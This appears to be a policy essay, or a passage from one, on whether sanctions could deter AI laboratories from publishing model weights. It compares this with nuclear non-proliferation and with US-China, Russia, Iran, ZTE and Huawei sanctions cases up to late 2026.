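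The Soviet Union also wanted to prevent nuclear proliferation. Coe argues that the two superpowers cooperated because each expected that if its own allies acquired weapons, the other's would too. On this view, American sanctions worked partly because countries under American pressure could not turn to Moscow for a bomb. No comparable arrangement exists for AI, and a Chinese laboratory under American pressure has its own government's support.

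American protection is another possible explanation. The countries most dependent on the United States often had American troops or security guarantees, so they had less need for a bomb of their own. But protection alone wouldn't explain why dependence mattered more after the mid-1970s. The numbers are also small enough that a few more new programmes among dependent countries after 1980 would have weakened the pattern considerably. Some of the decline may also be because many of the countries that most wanted a bomb had already started programmes.

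Coe and Fuhrmann accept that American sanctions helped to limit proliferation, and Macdonald finds the evidence for this convincing, but they question how much of the decline sanctions caused. The nuclear record is good evidence that the threat of sanctions can deter a dependent government, but that threat worked alongside a treaty, export controls and Soviet cooperation. A similar threat over AI models would have less support of this kind.

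### How publishing weights compares with building a bomb

Deterrence works best when the target knows exactly what it must not do. The American laws attached penalties to specific acts, such as importing reprocessing equipment without safeguards. Publishing model weights is at least as specific an act, although it is hard to define which models count as frontier. Most countries had also agreed to the nuclear rules by treaty, but no comparable treaty forbids publishing weights.

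A planned release of model weights is easier to foresee than a nuclear weapons programme. Governments usually hide their work on nuclear weapons, so other governments need good intelligence to detect it, whereas AI laboratories want publicity for their releases. Moonshot gave less than two weeks' notice of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, but its earlier releases had already shown that it was likely to publish the weights. An employee or thief could still leak a closed model's weights without warning, but sanctions against the company would be a poor way to prevent that.

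Advance warning of a release helps little if there is no time to respond. The United States had about two years to persuade South Korea to give up its reprocessing plant, and could increase the pressure along the way. A laboratory with a finished model can publish the weights in an afternoon. A government would therefore do better to announce the penalty before the laboratory trains the model, as Congress did for countries that had not yet started a nuclear programme. Sanctions can still push a country to dismantle an unfinished weapons programme, but once a model is released they can at best discourage the next release.

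Dependence on the sender matters most, because it has the strongest support in both the nuclear record and the studies of threats. South Korea and Taiwan risked losing their main protector, the United States. China has no comparable protection to lose, so trade is the only tie Miller counts that gives Washington much to threaten it with. Russia, another large power outside American protection, invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite Western threats of sanctions. A private laboratory may depend on American chips or customers even if its government does not, which is one reason Washington aimed its 2026 threats at Moonshot itself.

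France would be an intermediate case, an American ally that built its own bomb despite American opposition. Coe says American inducements failed there, as in Pakistan, because France expected to receive them anyway. An alliance does not make a government dependent enough to give up a technology it considers essential to its independence.

The number of capable actors makes the comparison even less favourable. Stopping four out of five countries from building a bomb is a considerable success, because the fifth usually doesn't share its weapons. But if one of five laboratories publishes its model, anyone can download it, so stopping the other four from publishing equally capable models achieves much less. If a threat had an 80 percent chance of stopping each laboratory, and each decided independently, the chance of stopping all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

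Laboratories controlled by the same government would not decide independently. Beijing could stop all the Chinese laboratories from releasing weights, or protect them all from sanctions. But Amazon and Mistral would remain outside its control, and more companies may reach the same level within months. A sender therefore needs a much higher success rate with weights than the United States needed with nuclear weapons. Scholars still reasonably describe American nuclear policy as a success, even though nine countries now have the bomb.

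## What happens when the target is a major economy?

Most targets in the sanctions record had much smaller economies than the countries that sanctioned them. Hufbauer and colleagues compare the two economies in each case, and the Dominican ratio below comes from their data. The other ratios are rough and use national output at market exchange rates, except for the Soviet Union, whose output Western analysts could only estimate.

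| Dispute | Sender's economy as a multiple of the target's |
|---|---|
| United States and El Salvador, 1987 | More than 1,000 |
| United States and the Dominican Republic, 1960 | 596 |
| India and Nepal, 1990 | About 90 |
| United States and European Union against Russia, 2021 | About 22 |
| United States and China, 1993 | About 15 |
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1980 | About 2 |
| United States and China, 2025 | About 1.6 |

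The average success rate of sanctions is a poor guide to China because it comes mostly from disputes between very unequal economies. Two of the five successes that Pape accepted, for example, were against El Salvador and Nepal. China's economy is now almost two-thirds the size of the American one, and among past targets only the Soviet Union's comes close to that.

A large economy is harder to coerce because a given dollar loss is a smaller share of its output and because it can retaliate with more damage. But China in 1993 and Russia both had much smaller economies than the countries pressuring them, and they still refused to comply.

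### The Soviet Union, China and Russia

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 4 January 1980 President Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of about 17 million tonnes of American grain to press Moscow to withdraw, though he still honoured an agreement that guaranteed the Soviet Union 8 million tonnes a year. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold Moscow far more grain than before, at higher prices, so Soviet imports fell only a few million tonnes short of what Moscow had planned. The US government spent more than $2 billion to protect its own farmers, who resented the embargo anyway. Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, as he had promised during his campaign, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

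A chip embargo would be harder to get around than a grain embargo, because advanced AI chips have far fewer sellers and grain is easy to buy elsewhere. But the sender would face the same problem at home if its exporters lost a large market.

That problem determined the outcome of the dispute with China in 1993 and 1994. In May 1993 President Bill Clinton gave China a year to make significant progress on human rights. If it failed, he would not renew its most-favoured-nation status, which gave Chinese goods the same tariff rates as goods from nearly all other American trading partners. Tariffs on many Chinese goods would have risen several times over.

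China had much more to lose than the United States. It sold the United States about $31.5 billion of goods in 1993, equal to about 7 percent of its output, while American sales to China were about $8.8 billion, or 0.1 percent of American output. Yet Beijing released only a few well-known dissidents, and it detained others around the time of Secretary of State Warren Christopher's visit in March 1994. American exporters were openly lobbying against the threat, which gave Beijing good reason to doubt it. In May 1994, Clinton renewed China's trade status and stopped linking it to human rights, although he acknowledged that China had not met all his conditions.

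The Russian case includes both compellence and deterrence. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. The United States, the European Union and their allies restricted finance, arms and some energy technology. They demanded that Russia return Crimea and stop supporting the separatists, but Russia kept Crimea. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) reviews the research on this period. That research suggests that the sanctioning countries lost exports, mostly in the European Union, but little total output, and that Russia lost more on average.

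In late 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine's border, and the same governments tried to deter an invasion. President Joe Biden warned Vladimir Putin of severe economic measures, and the G7 group of large democracies promised "massive consequences". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wanted some of the sanctions imposed immediately. The Biden administration refused, arguing that sanctions already in force could no longer deter Russia. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

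Putin may have expected a short war and gains that would outweigh almost any sanctions. He may also have underestimated the sanctions. The coalition froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, a step it had not specified beforehand, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later said that nobody could have predicted it. If the freeze really did surprise Moscow, it could not have helped deter the invasion.

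The sanctions did not force Russia to withdraw from Ukraine either, and it was still fighting there at the end of 2024. Its output fell by a little over 1 percent in 2022, then grew by about 4 percent a year in 2023 and 2024 as the government spent heavily on the war. The sanctions may still have done harm, because Russia might have grown faster without them and much of the extra output went to the army.

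The newest estimates of the sanctions' economic effects on the coalition come from Rios and colleagues, who used data on 129 countries for 2000–2024. They measured how prices and output in each of 42 sanctioning countries had moved before 2014 alongside those in countries that never sanctioned Russia. They then projected this relationship forward to estimate what would have happened if the 42 had not imposed sanctions. Prices relative to this projection were about 7.5 percent higher in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. They found no robust loss in output per person.

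The 7.5 percent figure depends on the starting point. The estimated effect on prices after 2022 is only about 2 percent when measured against the projection alone, which implies that prices were about 5 percent below the projection in 2019–2021. The increase remains in tests that use other reference periods. It also includes the effects of Russia's own cuts to energy supplies, so it reflects the whole confrontation rather than the sanctions alone.

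The coalition as a whole could withstand the confrontation, but the economic harm was much greater for members that relied on Russia for fossil fuels, a vital input. For each standard deviation by which a country's pre-war imports of these fuels exceeded the coalition average, its prices rose about 2.2 percentage points more and its annual growth was almost one point lower. The United States relies on China in a similar way for certain minerals.

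### How China raised the cost of American pressure

Counter-coercion is economic retaliation that raises a sender's costs. China built it up in stages. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its controls on chip technology, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its reviews of graphite exports. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and defence systems, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

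Some of these minerals are much easier to replace than others. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, but only 36 percent of its mined antimony.

The second stage began in April 2025, when President Donald Trump raised tariffs on almost every trading partner. China was the only country to retaliate in full, according to The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*. As the two sides retaliated against each other, some American duties on Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Beijing also introduced export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, among other things. China dominates rare-earth refining, so it could threaten industries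 from cars to defence.

Losing a cheap input can cause a large loss if nothing can replace it. Suppose a carmaker needs $50 worth of rare-earth magnets for each $40,000 car. It then loses $40,000 of output for every $50 of magnets that China withholds. China could therefore do far more damage by stopping trade in rare earths than the total value of that trade suggests.

The third stage started in late September 2025, when the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. The Entity List had applied only to the companies named on it, so an unlisted subsidiary could often go on buying controlled goods. The rule extended the restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, much as the US Treasury's financial sanctions cover companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. In October China expanded its rare-earth controls, "dramatically widening their scope", according to AsiaOne's *China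 extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the new rare-earth controls and agreed to buy more American farm products, and the United States gave tariff relief. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the United States as suspending the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending the rare-earth restrictions. In November China also suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States.

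| Government | Measure | When it began | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |
| China | Expanded rare-earth controls | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |

The original suspensions were for about a year. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to prolong the truce by two months, and both extended their suspensions in November. Neither has repealed the measures it suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the Affiliates Rule only until 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that Chinese exporters still need licences and cannot sell the minerals to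 American military users.

The exchange shows why counter-coercion can succeed where ordinary sanctions fail. China was asking the United States to stop doing something and could offer to stop its own retaliation in return. Each side could measure what it would gain, and either could restore its restrictions if the other cheated.

### The blacklistings that Washington held back

The truce also seems to have discouraged Washington from imposing sanctions it had planned but not yet announced. In 2025 a committee of several US government departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Commerce Department had still not listed them by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). Officials had flagged more than 100 companies, including these, as national security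 risks. One source said at least 75 of the Chinese companies due for listing worked on advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models.

A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of trying to get American chips through shell companies. Anthropic had also accused it of illicitly extracting capabilities from Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The stated concerns were unrelated to open weights, but they gave the US government several reasons to list one of China's best-known AI laboratories, and its own committee had approved the step.

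The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the list, had avoided adding Chinese parties since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions. The timing fits this account, since the Commerce Department added nobody to the list between October 2025 and June 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The sources were anonymous, and Kessler's bureau did not directly answer questions about the delay. The bureau had also failed to replace a Biden-era chip export rule that it had promised to replace early in 2025, so slowness at the bureau may explain part of the gap. Trump's wish for a trade deal may explain some of it too, though he needed a deal partly because of China's hold on rare earths.

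The fear of retaliation had some basis. Xu (2026) reported in *China vows to pursue US tariff cuts while decrying 'malicious' trade acts* that in June 2026 Beijing justified new restrictions on American firms as a response to a Pentagon blacklist. A listing that looks minor in Washington can therefore set off another round of restrictions.

The case also reverses the selection effect, since the target apparently deterred the sender. If the delay had never leaked, no dataset of threats or sanctions would have recorded the dispute. Disputes that go unrecorded in this way are most likely to involve powerful targets.

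### What Washington did anyway

Fear of retaliation did not stop every American measure. In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced rules that tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures.

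Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November was friendly. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But NDTV reported that the first accounts of the talks gave no starting date for the two countries' planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods. The chip dispute also remained open.

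Four days later the Commerce Department made its first additions to the Entity List in thirteen months. It added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation since 2024 for possibly diverting AI chips to China, and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department was under strong pressure to act after news broke of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China.

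Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. The listing lacked a designation, used earlier by Washington for Chinese companies, that covers more foreign-made products. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that other American rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now normally refuse Megaspeed a licence.

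On 24 November China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, despite its earlier warning. So far, China's leverage has not stopped Washington from restricting Chinese access to technology. It seems to have done more to protect particular Chinese companies, since the November measures covered chips and firms in Southeast Asia, and DeepSeek stayed off the list. A sanction on Moonshot would be the kind of measure Washington had avoided for a year.

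The truce may not last. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that the rate could double to 40 percent, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the new tariff was within the limits Beijing had accepted. China reserved the right to respond but did not say how. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the announcement part of a pattern before summits and did not expect it to derail relations.

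Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December. The main suspensions run out on 10 January 2027, shortly after a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that the Democrats had signalled they would push for stricter chip controls. If the truce collapses, Washington will have less reason not to sanction Chinese laboratories. It will also have less to offer the laboratories or Beijing in return for compliance, because the restrictions it could have promised to suspend will already be in force.

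### Who would lose more from a full break

A complete break in trade would probably hurt China more than the United States. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models a near-total cut in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries among 80 economies. It defines one country's power over another as the ability to cause a larger loss than it suffers, with each country's loss measured as a share of its own economic activity.

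The model uses data on what each of 50 industries in each country buys from all the others. When two countries stop trading, firms look for the same kind of input from their remaining suppliers, in proportion to what they already buy from each. Firms can't replace all of the lost trade, and the shortage spreads to their customers. Prices stay fixed, so the results cover the first shock but not later adjustment.

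The United States comes out as the stronger side against all 79 partners, and China against all but the United States. The size of the loss varies widely between pairs. In a break with the United States, Canada or Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity, and the United States about 1 percent or less. In a break with China, Vietnam would lose about a tenth and China a fraction of a percent. In the median pair, the weaker side loses a share more than four times as large as the stronger side's.

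Bhattathiripad and Veetil find that trade balances have almost no effect on their measure, although politicians often treat China's large trade surplus with the United States as the source of American leverage. The size of the two economies explains much more, mainly because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy.

This estimate seems hard to reconcile with 2025, when, according to The Straits Times, China's export controls helped pressure the stronger side into backing down. One reason is that governments rarely threaten to cut all trade, and instead choose the products that the other side can least replace. The model has only 50 industries and cannot separate gallium from more ordinary metals, so it probably understates the harm from losing a few critical minerals. American controls on advanced chips also target a product that is hard to replace, and the model may understate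 their effect on Chinese laboratories for the same reason.

The United States would lose less than China, but it may also be less willing to accept any loss. American voters ranked the cost of living as their main grievance when they heavily defeated Trump's Republican Party in the November 2026 midterm elections, so tariffs that raise prices are risky for him. Xi faces no such elections, although he also has reasons to avoid a crisis before the Communist Party congress in October 2027.

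To stop a model release, Washington would use a measure much smaller than a full economic break, such as adding one laboratory to the Entity List. This would cost the American economy almost nothing by itself, but China can retaliate far out of proportion to it. Washington therefore has to decide whether stopping a release is worth risking its supply of rare earths.

### If the model is American

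A foreign government that wanted to stop an American release, such as a successor to Amazon's Ergo, would face the same problem. No country has the upper hand over the United States in the trade model. But the model compares single countries, so it does not show what the European Union could do as a bloc.

The EU could use its AI rules more easily than it could impose sanctions. Its AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the European market and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. On Amazon's 2024 revenue of $638 billion, that would be about $19 billion. However, a company could try to satisfy European rules by excluding European users. Meta did this in 2025 with its Llama 4 licence, which withheld the right to use the model from people and companies based in the EU. Such a licence would not stop anyone elsewhere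 from downloading the weights.

The EU also has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which permits tariffs and limits on trade in services. It applies only when a foreign government uses economic pressure to interfere with the policies of the EU or its members. Publication of a model by an American company does not meet that condition. The instrument might apply if the US government threatened tariffs to stop the EU from enforcing its AI rules.

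China could restrict exports of rare earths or magnets that American data centres need. It could also use its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law or its Unreliable Entity List, which can bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China. The Hinrich Foundation describes the law as one of Beijing's preferred economic weapons, but says many of the 2025 additions to the list were symbolic. Neither the law nor the list would do much harm to an American company with few sales or suppliers in China.

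Researchers know less about how well Chinese sanctions work than about how well Western ones do. *Measuring Chinese economic sanctions 1949–2020* (Zhang and Shanks, 2025) found that existing datasets covered Chinese sanctions inconsistently and incompletely, and introduced a new one. These sanctions are hard to track partly because China did not officially acknowledge 87 percent of those it carried out between 1990 and 2023, according to *Just Do It* (2024). The paper also reports that China seldom threatens sanctions before imposing them.

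Beijing can drop a failed sanction without embarrassment if it never acknowledged imposing it. But a company facing unexplained customs delays may not know what it must do to end them, or whether complying would help. That makes unacknowledged sanctions a poor way to stop one specific act, such as publishing a model on a known date.

China's economic pressure has had "decidedly mixed" results, according to Medeiros and Polk (2025), who also note that it has turned some countries against China. RSIS's *China's Use of Economic Punishment* similarly finds that Chinese sanctions often fail to change the target's behaviour. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, China restricted tourism to South Korea and the business of the company that had provided the site. South Korea kept the system, but told China in 2017 that it was not considering further THAAD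 deployments.

China has done better at discouraging acts that other governments can easily give up. The Diplomat's *Data Shows China’s Coercive Diplomacy Isn’t Working* (2023) cites research by Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann, who found that when countries hosted the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, their exports to China fell by 17 percent on average. After Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, met the Dalai Lama in 2012, China froze relations with Britain. A year later Cameron said he had no plans to meet him again.

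An American laboratory would lose more by withholding a frontier model than Cameron lost from a cancelled meeting. China's strongest result, the 2025 truce, also came from a different kind of demand, since Beijing was asking Washington to remove restrictions on China itself. If Beijing demanded that Amazon keep its weights private, Washington could make the obvious reply and ask for the same restraint from Moonshot.

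## Can firms be coerced when their governments refuse?

A government that defies sanctions may still be unable to stop its companies from complying. The government considers its security, its reputation and the disputes it expects later, whereas a company mostly considers money. It compares what it would lose without access to markets, banks and suppliers with what it earns from the one line of business the sender wants it to drop.

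A simple rule, which leaves out patriotism and managers' personal fears, describes the choice. Let p be the chance that the sender carries out its threat, as the company sees it, and L the company's loss if that happens. Let G be the gain from carrying on, and H the penalty at home for obeying a foreign government. The company gives way if

pL > G + H

Suppose a company earns $50 million from a project and would lose $1 billion if sanctioned. It should drop the project if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 5 percent. If its own government would fine it $50 million for leaving, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

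The evidence about how companies respond comes mainly from individual cases.

### How secondary sanctions reach a company

American financial sanctions usually work through other companies' fear of losing access to dollars:

1. The US Treasury puts the target on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Americans must then freeze the target's property and stop dealing with it.
2. Banks around the world check their customers and payments against the list. A dollar payment between two foreign banks normally passes through accounts they hold at American banks, and an American bank has to stop any payment that involves a listed company.
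3. The Treasury warns foreign banks that they could lose those accounts, or join the list themselves, if they keep serving the target in any currency. This threat to third parties is the secondary sanction.
4. A bank that needs dollars drops the target as a customer.
5. Suppliers, insurers and shipping companies follow, because they can no longer get paid or because they fear the same penalty.
6. The target either gives up the disputed business and asks the Treasury to remove it from the list, or looks for partners with little to lose in the United States.

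US sanctions can block the money of a foreign company that is not itself under sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes how Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company that was not sanctioned, sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong trader through two American banks in July 2023 to buy oil. The banks never completed the transfers. The Treasury listed the trader in February 2024 as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and in May the banks told Haiyue that its money was frozen or held by the Treasury.

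The third step has limits when the bank is very large. In August 2026 the United States sanctioned dozens of people and companies in China and Hong Kong over Iran's finances but left out the major Chinese banks, apparently to avoid a wider confrontation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*.

The Entity List works through suppliers instead. It does not freeze a listed company's money, and banks can keep serving the company. The list is therefore a serious threat to a company that needs American technology, but a much weaker one to a company that mainly needs investors.

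### Companies that gave way

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement and gave foreign companies 90 or 180 days, depending on their business, to leave Iran or face American penalties. The European Union still supported the agreement. In August it updated its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions and lets them sue for the losses those sanctions cause.

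European companies left anyway. The French oil company Total had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field, a project worth almost $5 billion, and had spent less than €40 million on it. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, American investors held over 30 percent of its shares, and the company had more than $10 billion of assets in the United States. It failed to get a waiver from the US government and withdrew in August 2018. The carmaker PSA sold about 445,000 cars in Iran in 2017, but the country brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, and it suspended its joint ventures there. EU imports from Iran, mostly oil, fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019.

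The blocking statute failed largely because its penalties were small. In Germany, a company risked a fine of at most €500,000 for obeying the American sanctions. The French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions.

A company could also claim that it was leaving for commercial reasons. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Iran's Bank Melli, which sued under the blocking statute. The bank paid about €2,000 a month, while the Deutsche Telekom group earned roughly half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may have to prove that it did not end a contract because of American sanctions. But the court also told national courts to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses, which weakened the statute for the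 companies most exposed to American pressure.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE gave way because it lost its supplies. In 2017 it admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to a penalty of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department then found that ZTE had lied about punishing the staff responsible. In April 2018 the department issued a denial order, which forbade anyone to supply ZTE with American goods for seven years. American companies made perhaps a quarter of ZTE's components, including some it could not replace. Less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

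In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept ten years of monitoring by compliance staff chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the order on 13 July. Beijing had not told ZTE to resist, and President Xi had asked Trump to help the company. Washington wanted new managers and an end to illegal sales, so ZTE kept its main business. A supply ban can therefore stop a large Chinese company within weeks, but a laboratory told to withhold its best-known product would have more to give up than ZTE did.

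Allseas, a Swiss-based company, gave in to American pressure before Washington had imposed any penalty. In 2019 it was laying Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany that the German government supported. On 18 December two American senators warned its chief executive of "potentially fatal" sanctions. Two days later Trump signed a law threatening the owners of ships that laid pipe for the project. Allseas stopped work almost immediately, with about 94 percent of the pipeline in place. Of these cases, this one most resembles stopping a release, because a threat alone led a private company to halt a specific job near its end.

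### When someone else finishes the work

Russia finished Nord Stream 2 without Allseas in September 2021, 21 months after the company left. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company behind the project, used one of its own ships and a Russian barge, the Fortuna, which began laying pipe in December 2020. The United States sanctioned the barge and its owner a month later, but the owner had little American business to lose. The pipeline never delivered gas to customers, because Germany stopped its certification in February 2022 as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine.

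Something similar happened in Iran. The Chinese state oil company CNPC took over Total's share of the gas project but had left by October 2019, reportedly under American pressure. This suggests state ownership does not protect a company with large interests abroad from such pressure. China's small independent refineries, known as teapots, had few such interests and went on buying Iranian oil for years. Iran's government did not give way either, and in 2019 it began to exceed the nuclear agreement's limits on uranium enrichment.

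Secondary sanctions tend to move disputed business from companies exposed to the sanctioning country's economy to companies that aren't. Iran still loses money when its oil buyers are fewer and less efficient, so the sanctions have some value even when some trade continues. Partial success is worth much less with model weights, because a single unexposed laboratory can supply everyone, and it may need less than the year Russia took to bring in replacement ships.

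A government can sometimes keep even exposed companies from obeying another country's sanctions. After Poland declared martial law, President Ronald Reagan banned equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign manufacturers that used American designs. The European governments wanted the gas and the equipment orders. Britain forbade John Brown Engineering and three other companies to comply. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and the first three left by ship in late August.

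Washington cut the companies off from American goods, but within weeks it limited the penalty to oil and gas equipment. Reagan lifted the ban in November, and the pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

European governments got firms to defy American sanctions in 1982 but not in 2018, partly because the penalties were much heavier in 2018. Dresser France risked losing some American equipment, while Total risked losing most of its financing. The type of business also mattered, because France could order a factory on its own soil to deliver machines the factory had already contracted to sell, but the EU could not make Total invest in Iran for twenty years. Publishing weights is more like the 1982 delivery, since Beijing could order a laboratory to release a finished model and the laboratory could comply in a day.

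### Making a company obey and making it weaker

Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, faced much heavier pressure than ZTE and never gave way. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and in 2020 extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips produced with American technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and its revenue fell by 29 percent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021.

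Huawei then rebuilt its supply chain inside China. In August 2023 it launched a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that was also on the Entity List. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024 and about 880 billion in 2025, close to its peak before adjusting for inflation. In 2026 it is again a leading smartphone seller in China and is the country's main designer of AI chips. Its phone business abroad has not recovered, and its chips remain behind Nvidia's.

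ZTE knew what it had to do to end the denial order. The US government never gave Huawei comparable terms, so Huawei had little reason to change its conduct and a strong incentive to stop relying on American suppliers. The sanctions weakened Huawei for several years, which may have been their main purpose, but they also left the US government with less leverage over it.

The November rule on chips for data centres abroad resembles Huawei's case more than ZTE's. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days from the rule's start on 19 November to get licences or risk losing future chip shipments. The rule puts pressure on a third party, as secondary sanctions do, and a data centre in Thailand or Malaysia needs Nvidia's chips more than it needs any one customer.

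The restrictions could do considerable damage. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai may not release its next flagship until 2027. The chip rule causes only part of that delay, because American laboratories have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

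Yet, like earlier chip controls, the rule gives neither company a reason to keep its weights private. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports exemptions for systems used by online retailers and social media companies, but none for developers that stop publishing. The rule may also become less effective as laboratories learn to work with less computing power. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

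### New names for listed companies

A company can also avoid sanctions by continuing under another name. The United States restricted Sugon, a Chinese server manufacturer with military ties, in 2019. TechRepublic, citing *The New York Times*, reports that former Sugon executives then founded Nettrix, which took over Sugon's technology and customers. The Commerce Department did not add Nettrix to the Entity List until March 2025, almost six years after the United States restricted Sugon.

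The same round of listings included six subsidiaries of Inspur, another server manufacturer. Washington had listed the parent company in 2023, but Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. TechRepublic also reports that one subsidiary changed its registered address to a building about two kilometres from its parent, possibly to get around the restrictions.

The suspended Affiliates Rule would deal with most of Inspur's case, because it extends a listing to companies the listed company owns. It would not automatically cover a company like Nettrix if the founders owned it themselves. Officials would have to trace its staff, designs and customers, then list it separately.

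A company that renames itself to escape sanctions must win the trust of banks and suppliers again, and some will recognise it. The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* (2026) reports that the Chinese refineries Washington sanctioned over Iranian oil had trouble receiving crude and had to sell their products under different names. An AI laboratory would lose more by renaming itself, since much of the benefit of publishing a strong model comes from the reputation it brings. But if the laboratory only wanted to release a finished model, it could give the file to a new company, a university or an anonymous account.

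### China's laws against obeying foreign sanctions

China has tried to raise the cost of obeying Washington, which is H in the rule above. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

The implementing rules of March 2025 let officials themselves summon a company that has obeyed foreign sanctions, order it to change course, and take "corresponding disposal measures", a term the rules do not define. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *From Legislation to Action* that these powers apply to foreign as well as Chinese companies and give the authorities wide discretion.

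In April 2026, China issued rules that added a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or help apply measures it has declared improper. China can freeze their property, bar them from trading or investing there, and do the same to companies they control, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

Chinese companies have begun to use the courts. In February and March 2026, Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of the two American banks for the missing $40 million plus interest. Both cases are pending, according to Morrison Foerster. If Haiyue wins, American banks with business in China will have to count such claims as a cost of following American law, though $40 million is a small fraction of the penalties BNP Paribas paid.

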